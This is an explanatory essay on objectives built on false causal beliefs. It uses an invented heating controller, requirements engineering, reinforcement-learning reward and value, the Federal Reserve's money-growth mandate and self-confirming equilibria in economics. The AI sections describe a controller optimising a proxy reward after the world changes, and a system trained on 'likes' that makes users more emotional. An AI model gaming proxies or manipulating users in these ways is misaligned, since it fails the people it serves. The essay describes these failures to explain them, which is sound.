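# Objectives that rest on a false model of what an AI system's actions will affect

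## What it means for an objective to contain a theory of cause and effect

People who set a goal for an AI system or an institution often name something they believe will lead to what they want, rather than the thing they want. This goal is the system's objective, and whoever sets it is the designer, who may be an engineer, a legislature, or the people whose judgements train a model. If the designer is wrong about what leads to what, the system can fully meet its objective and still fail to achieve what the designer wanted. The problem is older than AI. In the 1970s, for example, the US Congress wrote a theory of money into the Federal Reserve's goals. Within AI research, the problem belongs to alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want.

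In an invented example, an engineer writes a software controller for the heating in a small office. A gas boiler sends hot water to one radiator, which has a motorised valve. The engineer wants the room warm while people work in it. The room has no thermometer, but the controller can read the valve's position, so she gives the controller one point for every minute the valve is open during the ten-hour working day. The controller gets all 600 points each day, and the room stays at 21°C.

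Two winters later, the landlord replaces the boiler with a heat pump that blows warm air through a duct in the ceiling. An electrician wires the heat pump's switch to the controller, but nobody changes how the controller earns points. The radiator valve still turns, but the pipe behind it holds cold water. The controller opens the valve at eight, leaves it open until six and collects its 600 points. It earns nothing for running the heat pump, so it leaves the heat pump off, and the room stays at 12°C.

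The valve and the switch are levers, the things the controller can change directly. A warm room is the end, which people want for itself. The open valve was a means, which the engineer wanted because she believed it would warm the room. That belief is the causal assumption. She used it only once, when she decided what to give points for, and it appears nowhere in the code. A more capable controller would not help her, because even one with a complete plan of the new pipework would still earn its 600 points by opening the valve.

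### Specification, assumption, requirement

Software engineers have had an exact way to state this since the 1990s. It comes from requirements engineering, the branch of their field that works out what a system is for, and mainly from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". Zave sums up the paper's view of the environment, the part of the world around the machine, by saying that for requirements "it is the only thing".

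The paper separates three sorts of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, defines briefly. A requirement describes the world as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption describes the world as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification describes something that programmers can build directly. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, restate the relation between the three for machine-learning systems:

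D, S ⊨ R

If the assumptions D hold and the machine does what the specification S prescribes, the requirement R holds. In the office, R is "the room is warm in working hours", S is "the valve is open in working hours", and D is "an open valve warms the room". The heat pump makes D false, so R no longer follows from S, even though S is still true.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) calls the relation an entailment rather than an implication, because an implication would itself be one more claim about the environment. He requires that someone be able to deduce R from the written assumptions and the specification "with no further knowledge of the environment". Designers can check this on paper. If they cannot deduce "room warm" from "valve open" and the written assumptions, they have relied on a fact that they did not write down. The engineer relied on several: a lit boiler, a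 full pipe, and a radiator connected to both.

Jackson's example is a lift. The software switches the motor and reads a sensor at each floor, but the customer cares about the position of the car, which the software can't sense or move directly. The design therefore relies on facts about the equipment. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software cuts the motor when the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. If a mechanic then fits a brake that stops the car in 3 inches, the same software still meets its specification but leaves passengers with a step of more than 5 inches.

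It is hard to say how often this happens. *Gathering Requirements*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning products, ranks wrong assumptions as a much more pressing problem than coding mistakes, although engineers spend most of their effort finding the latter. *tl;dr* (2024), on the future of software engineering under AI, calls missing or incorrect assumptions a major factor in software failures. These are practitioners' judgements, so I would not estimate a rate from them.

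### Reward, value and the transition model

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting themselves to collect more reward. Researchers describe this setting as a Markov decision process, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines in the usual way. The process has a set of states (valve open or shut, room warm or cold) and a set of actions (open the valve, shut it). The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. The reward function R assigns a number to what happens at each step. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

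The value of a state is the total discounted reward a system can expect from that state onwards. A designer writes the reward function, and value then follows from the reward, the transition model and how the system acts.

A two-step example shows the dependence. Suppose the engineer had rewarded the end itself, giving 10 for a step that finishes with the room warm and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. The room starts cold with the valve shut. In step one the controller opens the valve, but the room is still cold, so the reward is 0. In step two, with the boiler running, the open valve warms the room with probability 0.8, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The state "valve open, room cold" therefore has a value of 8, and opening the valve at the start is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, compared with 0 for leaving it shut.

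If the heat pump replaces the boiler, the 0.8 becomes 0. The value of an open valve then drops from 8 to 0, and the value of opening it drops from 7.2 to 0, even though the reward function has not changed.

So the open valve has no reward of its own under this scheme, and it has value only because of the boiler. When the engineer gives points for the valve, she takes a number that belongs in the value function and writes it into the reward function, where it stays fixed when the transition model changes. This is how an objective can contain a theory of cause and effect. The points for the valve are a proxy reward, which is the reward function the system actually optimises, as distinct from one that would express what the designer wants.

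Fu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply a formal test for such a theory. They work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. They call a reward r′ "disentangled" from a set of transition models if, under every model T in the set, the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) is the same for r′ as for the true reward r:

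π\*(r′, T) = π\*(r, T) for every T in the set

Giving points for the valve leads to the same behaviour as giving points for warmth if the set of worlds includes only the one with the boiler, but not if it also includes the one with the heat pump. Whether the two objectives are equivalent therefore depends on which worlds the designer thought to include, and the engineer thought only of the one with the boiler.

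*f-IRL* (2020) includes a theorem that a reward disentangled from all transition models must depend only on the state, not on the action or what follows it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A reward for the valve's position depends only on the state and still fails.

A learned reward can come to depend on a theory of cause and effect even when no engineer has chosen to reward a means to the goal. Many different reward functions fit the same expert behaviour. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) points out that some of them use the next state predicted by the training environment's transition function. In an environment that works differently, that prediction is wrong and the reward is misleading.

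### Three other errors

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) borrow Kerr's 1975 description of a mistake organisations make, "rewarding A, while hoping for B". The phrase fits the office controller, but it also fits failures that have other causes and need other remedies.

A designer may want the wrong outcome. Suppose the landlord sets the objective and wants the lowest possible heating bill. The controller leaves the heating off, the bill falls, and the staff work in their coats. The landlord has no false beliefs about the heating system to correct, and the staff object to his aim. Kenton and colleagues treat this as a normative question about whose wants should count, whether those of one person, a company, a country or all of humanity.

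A designer may also want the right outcome but measure it badly. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a person who rates a summary highly because it sounds credible, although it leaves out key points. The rater wants a good summary and looks at the summary itself, but misjudges it. Similarly, a thermometer mounted above the office photocopier would read too high because of the machine's heat.

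The remaining error arises in training, when the feedback may be correct but the system extrapolates from it in a way nobody intended. Ward and colleagues call this misgeneralisation. The engineer might install a good thermometer and give points for 21°C. For two winters, opening the valve always earns the points, and training leaves the controller with the goal of an open valve instead of a warm room. When the heat pump is installed after training has stopped, the controller still opens the valve and the room goes cold. A visitor could not tell this office from the one where the engineer gave points for the valve. The two could be distinguished by the scores in the log, because a controller given points for warmth now scores nothing, while one given points for the valve still scores 600. Kenton and colleagues discuss the same gap as the inner alignment problem.

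Another check is to tell the designer the truth and see whether she changes the objective. An engineer who learns that the valve heats nothing will remove the points for it, while a landlord who wants a low bill won't mind. Researchers later turned this intuition into a formal definition of misspecification, based on what the designer believes about the system.

The boundary between means and measures is not clean. A means comes before the end in the causal chain, and a measure comes after it. For example, an open valve causes warmth, which causes the reading on a thermometer. But both depend on a belief about causes, and the formula D, S ⊨ R covers both. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* describes a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Air conditioning also speeds up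 the engine, so on a hot day the brake may release when nobody is ready to drive. The brake release works correctly, but the software relies on a false belief about what a rise in engine speed means.

Training a system to increase a measure can also lead it to change the people being measured. Ward and colleagues note that a system trained to collect "likes" may get more of them by making its users more emotional. Kenton and colleagues use "proxy objective" for anything that is easier to measure than what people want and imperfect in some way. The term therefore covers both things that control an outcome, like valves, and things that only measure it, like thermometers.

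Ends and means are harder to tell apart when the designer is a group. Some members of a committee may want the stated goal for itself, and others only for what they think it will bring about. If that belief is false, it undermines the objective only for the second group. The line between a bad objective and bad learning also depends on what counts as misspecification. Kenton and colleagues include a designer's failure to say what a system should do in unfamiliar conditions. By that definition, the engineer would share the blame for the controller with the good thermometer.

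### False from the start, or true until something changed

In 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran the runway at Warsaw. According to *Gathering Requirements*, the aircraft's software had to block the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane after landing, while the plane was in the air. It treated the plane as being on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. That day the wheels slid on a film of water and the wind kept the weight off one landing gear, so for several seconds neither condition held and the software blocked the reversers, as specified. The designers had assumed that a plane on the ground would always meet one of the two conditions. This was false from the start, but ordinary landings had not revealed it. Van Lamsweerde is more careful and says only that a wrong assumption of this sort might have caused the accident.

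The engineer's belief about the valve was true for two winters and then became false. Van Lamsweerde considers assumptions in general more likely to change than the laws of nature that designers also rely on. An assumption can also become false because someone moves the system, even if nothing changes in its original surroundings. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an image classifier that developers built for good light and someone later uses in the dark.

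The system can also make an assumption false. Jackson warns that a new machine nearly always changes its surroundings, so designers have to describe the world as it will be with the machine running. Jackson also warns that traffic and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. *Gathering Requirements* gives the example of a smartwatch that detects falls. The developers assume that people will always wear it, but after a few false alarms, some wearers may take it off to do the gardening.

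When an error can be caught depends on whether the assumption was false from the start or became false later. Testers could have found the flaw in the landing logic before the aircraft flew, if they had thought of a wet runway and a strong crosswind. No test before launch would have found anything wrong with the valve, because it did heat the room on launch day. For assumptions that may become false later, the AMLAS guidance recommends checking the key ones for as long as the system operates. Van Lamsweerde adds that a written argument from assumptions to requirements shows which specifications have to change when an assumption stops being true.

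Bennaceur and colleagues list the possible repairs. The engineer can change the specification so that the controller runs the heat pump. She can revise the requirement if people turn out to need something slightly different from a warm room. Or she can document the assumption's limits and declare the controller fit only for buildings with boilers, though this office would still be cold.

All of these repairs depend on somebody noticing the problem. The engineer can notice it only if she knows the room's temperature, which she left out of the objective because the valve was easier to read. In an office, a cheap thermometer solves this. When the end takes years to appear, or nobody can observe it separately from the means, checking the assumption may take as much effort as the designer hoped to save by naming the means instead.

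## Congress writes a theory of money into the Federal Reserve's goals, 1975–2000

When a central bank changes interest rates, the effects on prices and jobs may take a year or more to appear, and by then other events have affected them too. The amount of money in the economy is much easier to track because banks regularly report their deposits. In the 1970s, Congress gave the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), an objective for the growth of money and credit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Aggregates* (2009) traces this to a growing conviction among influential members of Congress that too much money growth was driving up inflation.

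### The sentence, clause by clause

The Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* reproduces the objective, a single sentence from the Federal Reserve Act. That sentence requires the Fed's Board of Governors and its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets monetary policy, to "maintain long run growth of the monetary and credit aggregates". Monetary aggregates are totals of money. The narrowest common one, M1, is mainly cash plus deposits that people can write cheques on. M2 adds savings accounts, time deposits and some money market funds. Credit aggregates are totals of what governments, households and businesses have borrowed.

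The growth of money and credit has to be "commensurate with the economy's long run potential to increase production". If workers and factories can produce 3% more each year, money and credit should grow at a pace that suits that increase. The law requires this growth "so as to promote effectively the goals of maximum employment, stable prices ...".

The Fed can't directly set any of the things in this sentence. It buys and sells government securities, which changes the reserves that banks hold and so how much they can lend. Money growth is meant as a means to the goals of jobs and stable prices. The words in the middle contain the causal assumption that these goals will follow if money and credit grow at the right pace.

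A lawyer could read "so as to" more loosely, as an instruction to pick whatever money growth best serves the goals. That reading still depends on a weaker form of the theory, because the Fed can pick money growth to serve employment only if money growth affects employment.

The third goal, moderate long-term interest rates, fits oddly with the other two. In *Good News* (1975), Representative Henry Reuss told the House that lower long-term rates would stimulate homebuilding and investment and so reduce unemployment, which makes them a means to another goal. Frederic Mishkin, a later Fed governor quoted in Zhu's *Federal Reserve Reform Act of 1977*, treated low long-term rates as a consequence of a stable economy because they can last only in one. For that reason, most people leave out the third goal and speak of the Fed's "dual mandate" of employment and prices.

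### From a resolution to a statute

In March 1975, with unemployment and inflation both high, Congress passed *H. Con. Res. 133*, a resolution that expressed its wishes without making law. Among its reasons, Congress stated the causal assumption that the economy's performance "in part is affected by changes in the rate of growth" of money and credit. It asked the Fed to encourage lower long-term interest rates and faster growth of money and credit in the first half of 1975. For the long run, it used almost exactly the words now in section 2A, which it later added to the Federal Reserve Act.

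The resolution also asked the Board to appear before Congress twice a year and present its planned ranges for money and credit growth over the next twelve months. The Fed did not have to hit those ranges if it decided that changing conditions made them impossible or unwise, but it had to explain why.

The words "and credit" came from an objection by Arthur Burns, then the Fed's chairman, to a 1975 Senate draft that mentioned only the money supply, according to *The Federal Reserve's Forgotten Credit Mandate*, a 2025 Note in the *Harvard Law Review*. Burns argued that Congress should not single out one financial factor, because people's willingness to use their money depends heavily on how easily and cheaply they can borrow. This was the weak point in the theory, since a given amount of money can support very different amounts of spending.

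Burns told Congress in May 1976 that the ranges were useful guides. The objective, he said, was to help the economy expand and keep prices stable, not to achieve "any preconceived growth rates of monetary or credit aggregates" (Burns, 1976).

His critics thought he had made the ranges almost meaningless. The Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of monetarists (economists who hold that money growth largely determines spending and inflation), complained in 1976 that the Fed missed its announced target and restarted the calculation every quarter. If the money supply is 100 and the target is 5% growth in a year, it should reach about 101.2 after three months. If it reaches 103 instead, and the Fed measures the next year's growth from 103, the Fed never removes the extra 1.8.

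President Carter signed the Federal Reserve Reform Act in November 1977, which added the sentence on long-run growth of money and credit to the Federal Reserve Act as section 2A. The Humphrey-Hawkins Act of October 1978 kept that sentence but changed the reporting requirements. The U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (1998) records that, from 1979, the Board had to send Congress written reports with its ranges for money and credit by 20 February and 20 July each year. Congress still let the Board miss the ranges and still required it to explain why.

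The 1978 Act also set targets for unemployment and inflation. According to *The Federal Reserve's "Dual Mandate"* (Steelman, 2011), unemployment was to be no more than 4% and inflation no more than 3% within five years, and inflation was to fall to zero by 1988, as long as lowering it did not get in the way of the employment goal. These targets were separate from Congress's instructions about money, and the two were guaranteed to agree only if a theory of how money affects employment and prices was correct.

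### The equation behind the sentence

Economists write the theory as the equation of exchange:

MV = PY

M is the amount of money. V is its velocity, the number of times an average dollar is spent in a year. P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods and services, so PY is total spending in dollars. Economists can't observe V directly, so they calculate it by dividing total spending, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), by the amount of money.

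Economists calculate V from the other terms in the equation, so the equation is always true and predicts nothing. It becomes a theory when someone adds a claim about V. If velocity is constant, 5% more money means 5% more spending. If velocity falls by 3% in the same year, spending grows by only about 2% (1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185). If the economy can produce 3% more, this is too little spending to buy all the output at the old prices. Either prices fall by about 1%, or some goods go unsold and firms need fewer workers, and the equation does not determine which.

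The sentence in section 2A makes sense if velocity is constant. When money grows at the same rate as the economy's capacity to produce, spending grows at that rate too, which is just enough to buy the extra goods at unchanged prices.

The theory can be useful even if velocity changes, provided the changes are predictable. From 1959 to 1981 the velocity of M1 rose by about 3.3% a year. In an economy with 3% potential growth, 3% growth in M1 would then have produced about 6.4% more spending and over 3% inflation. A central bank that knew the trend could allow for it by keeping M1 roughly flat, but it couldn't allow for a change it didn't foresee.

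The theory also requires that the Fed can control the money supply and that money growth causes changes in spending, rather than the other way round. The Fed influences bank reserves, but the money supply also depends on how much the public decides to hold in cash, current accounts and savings.

The evidence on this was mixed from early on. In 1972 the economist Christopher Sims found that past growth in M1 helped to forecast total spending in data from 1947 to 1969. In a similar 1980 study of industrial production, he added a short-term interest rate, and M1 no longer helped. Such tests show only whether one series improves the forecast of another. The Congressional Research Service doubts that economists will ever agree on which way the causation runs.

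### M1 and then M2 stop working

In 1973 most economists believed that the demand for M1 was stable. The main evidence was an equation by Stephen Goldfeld of Princeton, which related the money people held to their incomes and to interest rates. Starting in 1974, the year before the resolution, people held less money than his equation implied, and the error grew throughout the decade. Goldfeld called this "the case of the missing money". *Monetary Aggregates and Monetary Policy at the Federal Reserve* (Bernanke, 2006), a speech by the Fed's chairman at the time, notes that the relationship began to fail just when the Fed started to set money targets.

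Economists published papers on the missing money for years. Banking rules explained much of it. Banks could not pay interest on ordinary current accounts, so as market rates rose, businesses found ways to keep less in them. Banks also invented accounts that paid interest and still allowed cheques. Meanwhile, more and more dollar notes went abroad, where they still counted as part of M1 but were not being spent in the United States.

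The Fed made its most serious attempt to control the money supply in October 1979, when, under Paul Volcker, it began to steer bank reserves to slow the growth of M1 and M2. M1's velocity had by then stayed close to its upward trend for twenty years, but in 1981 the trend ended and velocity began to fall. The Fed gave up the procedure in October 1982 and stopped setting a target range for M1 in 1987.

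Volcker's policy brought inflation down from more than 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983, while unemployment rose from roughly 7% to more than 10%. This is good evidence that severe monetary restraint lowers inflation, but it doesn't show that a given growth rate of M1 leads to a given growth rate of spending. The Fed would have needed that relationship to choose its ranges for money growth.

Attention moved to M2, which had a better record. From 1959 to 1988 its velocity mostly stayed between 1.62 and 1.75, with no trend. Fed economists used M2 to predict long-run inflation in a model called P\* (P-star), which made the front page of the *New York Times*.

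M2 then became unreliable too. Falling interest rates in the early 1990s should have encouraged people to hold more money, lowering its velocity, but velocity rose sharply. Unadjusted P\* forecasts would have shown prices falling in 1991 and 1992, but prices did not fall. One possible reason is that savers were moving money into mutual funds, since the economist Duca got somewhat better forecasts for 1990 to 1994 by adding such funds to M2.

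The Congressional Research Service's averages show how the link between M2 and spending loosened. The last column subtracts M2 growth from spending growth, which gives roughly the yearly change in velocity:

| Period | Growth of M2, per year | Growth of total spending (nominal GDP), per year | Gap, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960s | 7.3% | 7.2% | −0.1 |
| 1970s | 9.9% | 11.2% | +1.3 |
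| 1980s | 8.0% | 8.8% | +0.8 |
| 1990s | 3.8% | 6.0% | +2.2 |
| 2000 to 2008 | 6.3% | 4.8% | −1.5 |

On 20 July 1993 Alan Greenspan, Volcker's successor, told a House subcommittee that the relationships between money and income, and between money and prices, had "largely broken down". In the testimony, excerpted by Equitable Growth, he said that M2 was no longer a reliable indicator and that no single variable had yet replaced it. He also announced a lower range for M2 growth, 1 to 5%, and called the change purely technical. The Fed was adjusting its stated objective to fit slow money growth and did not intend to tighten policy.

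Other totals supported the opposite conclusion in 1993. The Shadow Open Market Committee called policy highly expansive that year because the monetary base, which consists of currency and bank reserves, had grown by 11% in a year. Total spending was growing by 5 to 5.5%. Congress had written "aggregates" without naming one, so a reader could now use the word to argue for either tighter or looser money.

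Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers rely on it. Bernanke thinks this probably matters less in the United States than elsewhere, because the Fed had never relied on these relationships systematically, except perhaps between 1979 and 1982. He mainly blames deregulation and new financial products. If he is right, the belief about money was closer to the engineer's belief about her boiler than to the flaw in the aircraft's landing logic, because it had fitted decades of data before the financial system changed. But the change in M1 had already started when Congress wrote the belief into the Fed's goals.

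### Why nobody had to repeal it

The Fed kept publishing ranges for M2 and the broader M3 for seven years after Greenspan's testimony. In July 2000, as the reporting requirement was lapsing, it announced that it would stop. That December, in the American Homeownership and Economic Opportunity Act, Congress struck everything in section 2A after the first sentence, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (2021). The first sentence, which orders the Fed to maintain the growth of money and credit, is still in force.

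The part of section 2A that Congress removed included the Fed's permission to miss its ranges when conditions changed. The theory of money is still in the section today, without that permission.

The Fed had little need for Congress to repeal the law, because the sentence that directed it to manage money growth also stated the goals, including jobs and stable prices. When the link between money growth and those goals failed, officials could pursue the goals in other ways. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported in August 1993 that the Fed had moved from money growth to real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation. The office controller could not change its method in this way because the engineer had given it an objective that covered only the valve and didn't mention warmth.

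The wording also made it hard to prove that the Fed was disobeying Congress. Congress set no numerical target, gave no end date for the "long run", and did not define the aggregates. The Fed compiles the statistics and has changed their definitions, including in 1980. It stopped publishing M3 in 2006.

Zaring and Zhang (2023) find in *The Federal Reserve's Mandates* that people rarely sue the Fed and that judges defer heavily to financial regulators. Several lawsuits over monetary policy failed because the plaintiffs could not show that a court was entitled to hear their cases. Members of Congress, meanwhile, complained about results such as unemployment, which interested far more voters than a dispute about the proper growth of M1 would have. At a 1982 hearing, the chairman of the House banking committee asked Volcker how many Americans would have to lose their jobs to bring inflation down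 further.

So the false assumption in the statute did limited damage, because the Federal Reserve could read the statute's purpose and had room to follow it. That is an argument for stating ends alongside means. But it also leaves the institution to decide when its instructions no longer apply, which some lawyers object to.

### Dead letter or binding command

The goals are usually read as binding law and the money clause as a historical leftover. Zaring and Zhang cite section 2A as Congress's instruction to the Fed to control inflation and maximise employment, and they do not treat money growth as a separate duty. James K. Galbraith has called the 1978 Act "a dead letter from the first day". He meant the whole Act, but the description fits the money clause reasonably well, since the Fed set its ranges for years without letting them determine policy.

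The *Harvard Law Review* Note argues that this reading ignores half the sentence. Congress ordered the Fed to maintain the growth of money and credit, and gave the goals as its reason. The Note concludes that the Fed has one mandate, to regulate credit. In its view, if banks lend too much, the Fed should act even when prices are steady. If prices rise for some other reason, such as an oil shock, the Fed should leave the problem to Congress and the President, who have other tools.

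Much of the Note's evidence is historical. In 1923 the Fed described its job as limiting the volume of credit to what a matching increase in the nation's productivity would justify, which is close to the language of section 2A. Congress gave it powers over lending for share purchases in 1934, and it regulated the down payments and repayment periods of consumer loans intermittently from 1941 to 1952. On the Note's view, Volcker exceeded his authority when he tried to defeat inflation whatever its source, and the Fed should have done more in the 1980s to restrain the junk bonds that later helped to bankrupt several savings institutions.

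The Note makes a strong point about the grammar, and it takes cause and effect seriously when it argues that the Fed should ask what is pushing prices up before raising interest rates. The history of the sentence gives its reading less support. The Congress that first approved these words in 1975 also told the Fed that it could miss its ranges, and a year later Burns told Congress that hitting growth rates for money or credit was not the objective. It is hard to believe that either Congress or the Fed understood the sentence as an order to manage credit and leave prices to others.

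If the mandate covered only credit growth, the Fed would have to keep credit growing at the prescribed pace even when that pace no longer supported employment or stable prices. The Note answers that other parts of the government would look after those goals, but it also acknowledges that they had failed to stop inflation in the 1970s.

Monetarists defend the clause differently, saying the theory was right over the long run, which is the period Congress specified. Between 1960 and 2008, M2 grew by 7.0% a year and real output by 3.3%. The difference, 3.7 percentage points, equals the average rate of inflation. The Manhattan Institute's *Money Still Matters* traces economists' loss of faith in money largely to a few papers from the early 1990s, and other economists disputed some of those findings at the time.

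The pandemic is the monetarists' best recent evidence. M2 grew by roughly a quarter during 2020, far faster than in any year of the 1970s, and inflation reached 9% in June 2022. Someone watching M2 would have had reason to worry well before prices rose sharply.

Turning that worry into a policy would have been difficult, though. Total spending hardly changed over 2020 as a whole, so velocity must have fallen by about a fifth, and the equation could not be used to predict when it would recover. Supply shortages were also pushing up prices, and some economists blame them for most of the inflation. The long-run average is also weaker evidence than it looks, because M2 grew more slowly than spending in the 1990s and faster in the 2000s, and the two errors partly cancel. In late 2003 M2 shrank at the fastest rate since 1959 with no evident effect on prices or spending.

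These two attempts to revive the clause lead to opposite advice about 2021. For a monetarist, the growth of M2 was a reason to tighten early. The Note doubts that money and credit caused the inflation, so it suggests that the Fed perhaps should not have tightened at all. Both sides rely on the same sentence, and only evidence about what caused the inflation could decide between them. Bernanke's more modest position in 2006 was that the Fed would be unwise to rely heavily on money to guide policy, but that money was still worth watching as one source of information among many.

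### A statute that leaves the means open

The British Parliament, by contrast, did not mention money, credit or interest rates when it set the Bank of England's objectives in 1998. Under section 11 of the Bank of England Act, the objectives are "to maintain price stability" and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and employment. Salib and Ghazaleh (2025), in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*, report that Gordon Brown, the finance minister who introduced the objectives, had wanted them to be "exactly the same as the Fed". The final wording was much closer to the 1992 treaty that set the European Central Bank's goals.

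Salib and Ghazaleh credit this wording with letting the Bank adopt new instruments, especially quantitative easing, in which it creates money to buy bonds. The finance minister also writes to the Bank at least once a year to specify what the objectives mean. The Bank's policy committee can therefore revise its beliefs about which instruments affect prices without asking Parliament to change the law.

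Parliament also relied on theory to some extent. Many economists value stable prices mainly as a means of helping businesses to plan, invest and hire. For them, putting price stability first makes sense only if it does lead to growth and jobs. In 2020 Brown himself called for the Bank to take unemployment as seriously as inflation.

Leaving the means open also makes a central bank harder to supervise. A reliable money target would let a legislature check the bank's work within months, before the effects on prices and jobs arrived. The San Francisco Fed pointed out in a May 1975 letter that Congress could use the announced ranges to approve or disapprove of a policy before the Fed carried it out. The Congressional Research Service warns that without a dependable indicator, overseers have to rely heavily on the Fed's own account of its performance.

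## Economists explain how a wrong model survives its own data, 1975–2016

The theory of money in section 2A failed publicly. But a false belief about cause and effect can last for decades without leading to a bad forecast, if the policy based on it produces only data that fit the belief. Economists worked this out mostly by studying governments that had good goals but were mistaken about how to achieve them.

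### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He was thinking of the Bank's estimate of how the amount of money people in Britain held responded to interest rates, which stopped working in the early 1970s, when the Bank came to rely on it. His law describes a tendency without specifying a single cause. Banks may find ways around a control, for example, or the two quantities may have moved together only because of a third factor.

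In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticised the way forecasters compared government policies. They estimated how households and firms had behaved in the past, then calculated what different policies would do if that behaviour stayed the same. Lucas objected that people who plan ahead choose their behaviour partly in response to policy, so changing the policy also changes their behaviour and the numbers in the forecasters' equations. He concluded that such comparisons are "invalid regardless of the performance of these models over the sample period" (quoted in Sargent and Söderström, 2000, *The conquest of American inflation*).

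Suppose wages have risen by 3% a year for a decade because everyone expected 3% inflation. An equation fitted to that decade will predict 3% wage growth. A government that uses it to plan for 8% inflation will expect labour to become cheaper and firms to hire more. But once workers expect 8% inflation, they will ask for 8% raises, and labour will not become cheaper.

Goodhart described relationships that fail when policymakers use them, so the failure shows up in the data. Lucas's objection applies even to an equation that fits the past perfectly and forecasts well while the policy stays the same. Such an equation is wrong only about what would happen under a different policy. Unlike Goodhart's law, Lucas's argument also points to a remedy, which is to model what people want and what constrains them, and then work out their behaviour again for each policy.

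### A government that is wrong and never surprised

One of Lucas's targets was the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow found the pattern in US data in 1960 and suggested that a government could accept more inflation in return for less unemployment. Inflation rose over the following years, but average unemployment did not fall.

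Many economists came to explain this by people's expectations of inflation. If prices rise faster than workers and firms expected when they agreed wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, they build it into wages, and unemployment returns to what economists call its natural rate.

Take a natural rate of 5%, and suppose each percentage point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point:

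U = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

U is unemployment, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The government doesn't know that expectations matter. It believes

U = 10 − π

and it chooses inflation to make U² + π² as small as possible, because it dislikes both. The numbers come from QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online lecture with computer code that follows a 1999 book by the economist Thomas Sargent.

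The government believes the sum is (10 − π)² + π², which is smallest at 5% inflation. At that rate, it expects 5% unemployment and a sum of 25 + 25 = 50. People can see what the government is doing, so they expect 5% inflation. Inflation therefore doesn't surprise them, and the true equation gives 5% unemployment, exactly as the government forecast.

A government that knew the true equation would choose zero inflation. People would come to expect zero, unemployment would still be 5%, and the sum would be 25 instead of 50. But the government with the false belief thinks zero inflation would mean 10% unemployment and a sum of 100, so it doesn't want to try it.

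Small accidents don't help the government either. Suppose an unexpected rise in oil prices pushes inflation to 5.3% when people expected 5%. The true equation gives unemployment of 5 − 0.3 = 4.7%, and the government's equation gives 10 − 5.3 = 4.7%. A statistician with a century of data on such accidents would estimate that each point of inflation lowers unemployment by one point, just as the government believes.

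The two equations agree because the government's equation is the true one with people's expectations fixed at 5%: 5 − (π − 5) = 10 − π. Half of the 10 results from the government's own policy and would go away if the policy changed, but the government treats all of it as a fact about the economy.

Sargent calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, a term that Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in game theory in 1993. The government follows the policy that is best under its model, and the model fits all the data that the policy produces. The model may still be wrong about every policy the government doesn't try.

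A government can arrive at such a belief by learning honestly from its mistakes. Suppose it starts with U = 5 − π, which is true while people expect no inflation, and chooses 2.5%. It then waits for expectations to catch up, adjusts the constant in its equation to fit the new data, and chooses again:

| Government's belief | Inflation it chooses | Unemployment it expects | Unemployment once people expect that inflation |
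| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U = 5 − π | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| U = 7.5 − π | 3.75% | 3.75% | 5% |
| U = 8.75 − π | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5% |
| U = 9.38 − π | 4.69% | 4.69% | 5% |
| U = 10 − π, after many rounds | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Its forecasts are wrong at first, but the error halves each time and finally disappears. By then inflation has doubled, and unemployment is no lower than it would have been at zero inflation. QuantEcon shows that this equilibrium is unique and that a government that keeps re-estimating its equation can converge to it.

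The result also depends on the direction of the regression, which looks like a technicality. The government above regresses unemployment on inflation. It could instead regress inflation on unemployment and then solve the equation for unemployment. Unemployment also moves for reasons unrelated to inflation, so the estimated link is weak. If these other shocks to unemployment are as large as the shocks to inflation, inflation appears to fall by only half a point for each extra point of unemployment. Each extra point of inflation then seems to lower unemployment by two points. The government ends up believing U = 25 − 2π, chooses 10% inflation, and again gets the 5% unemployment it expected.

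### The experiment that would expose the error

The two equations give different predictions only when inflation differs from 5% and people expect it. To find out which equation is right, the government could announce zero inflation, convince people that it will follow through, and wait. Unemployment would settle at 5%, whereas the false equation predicts 10%.

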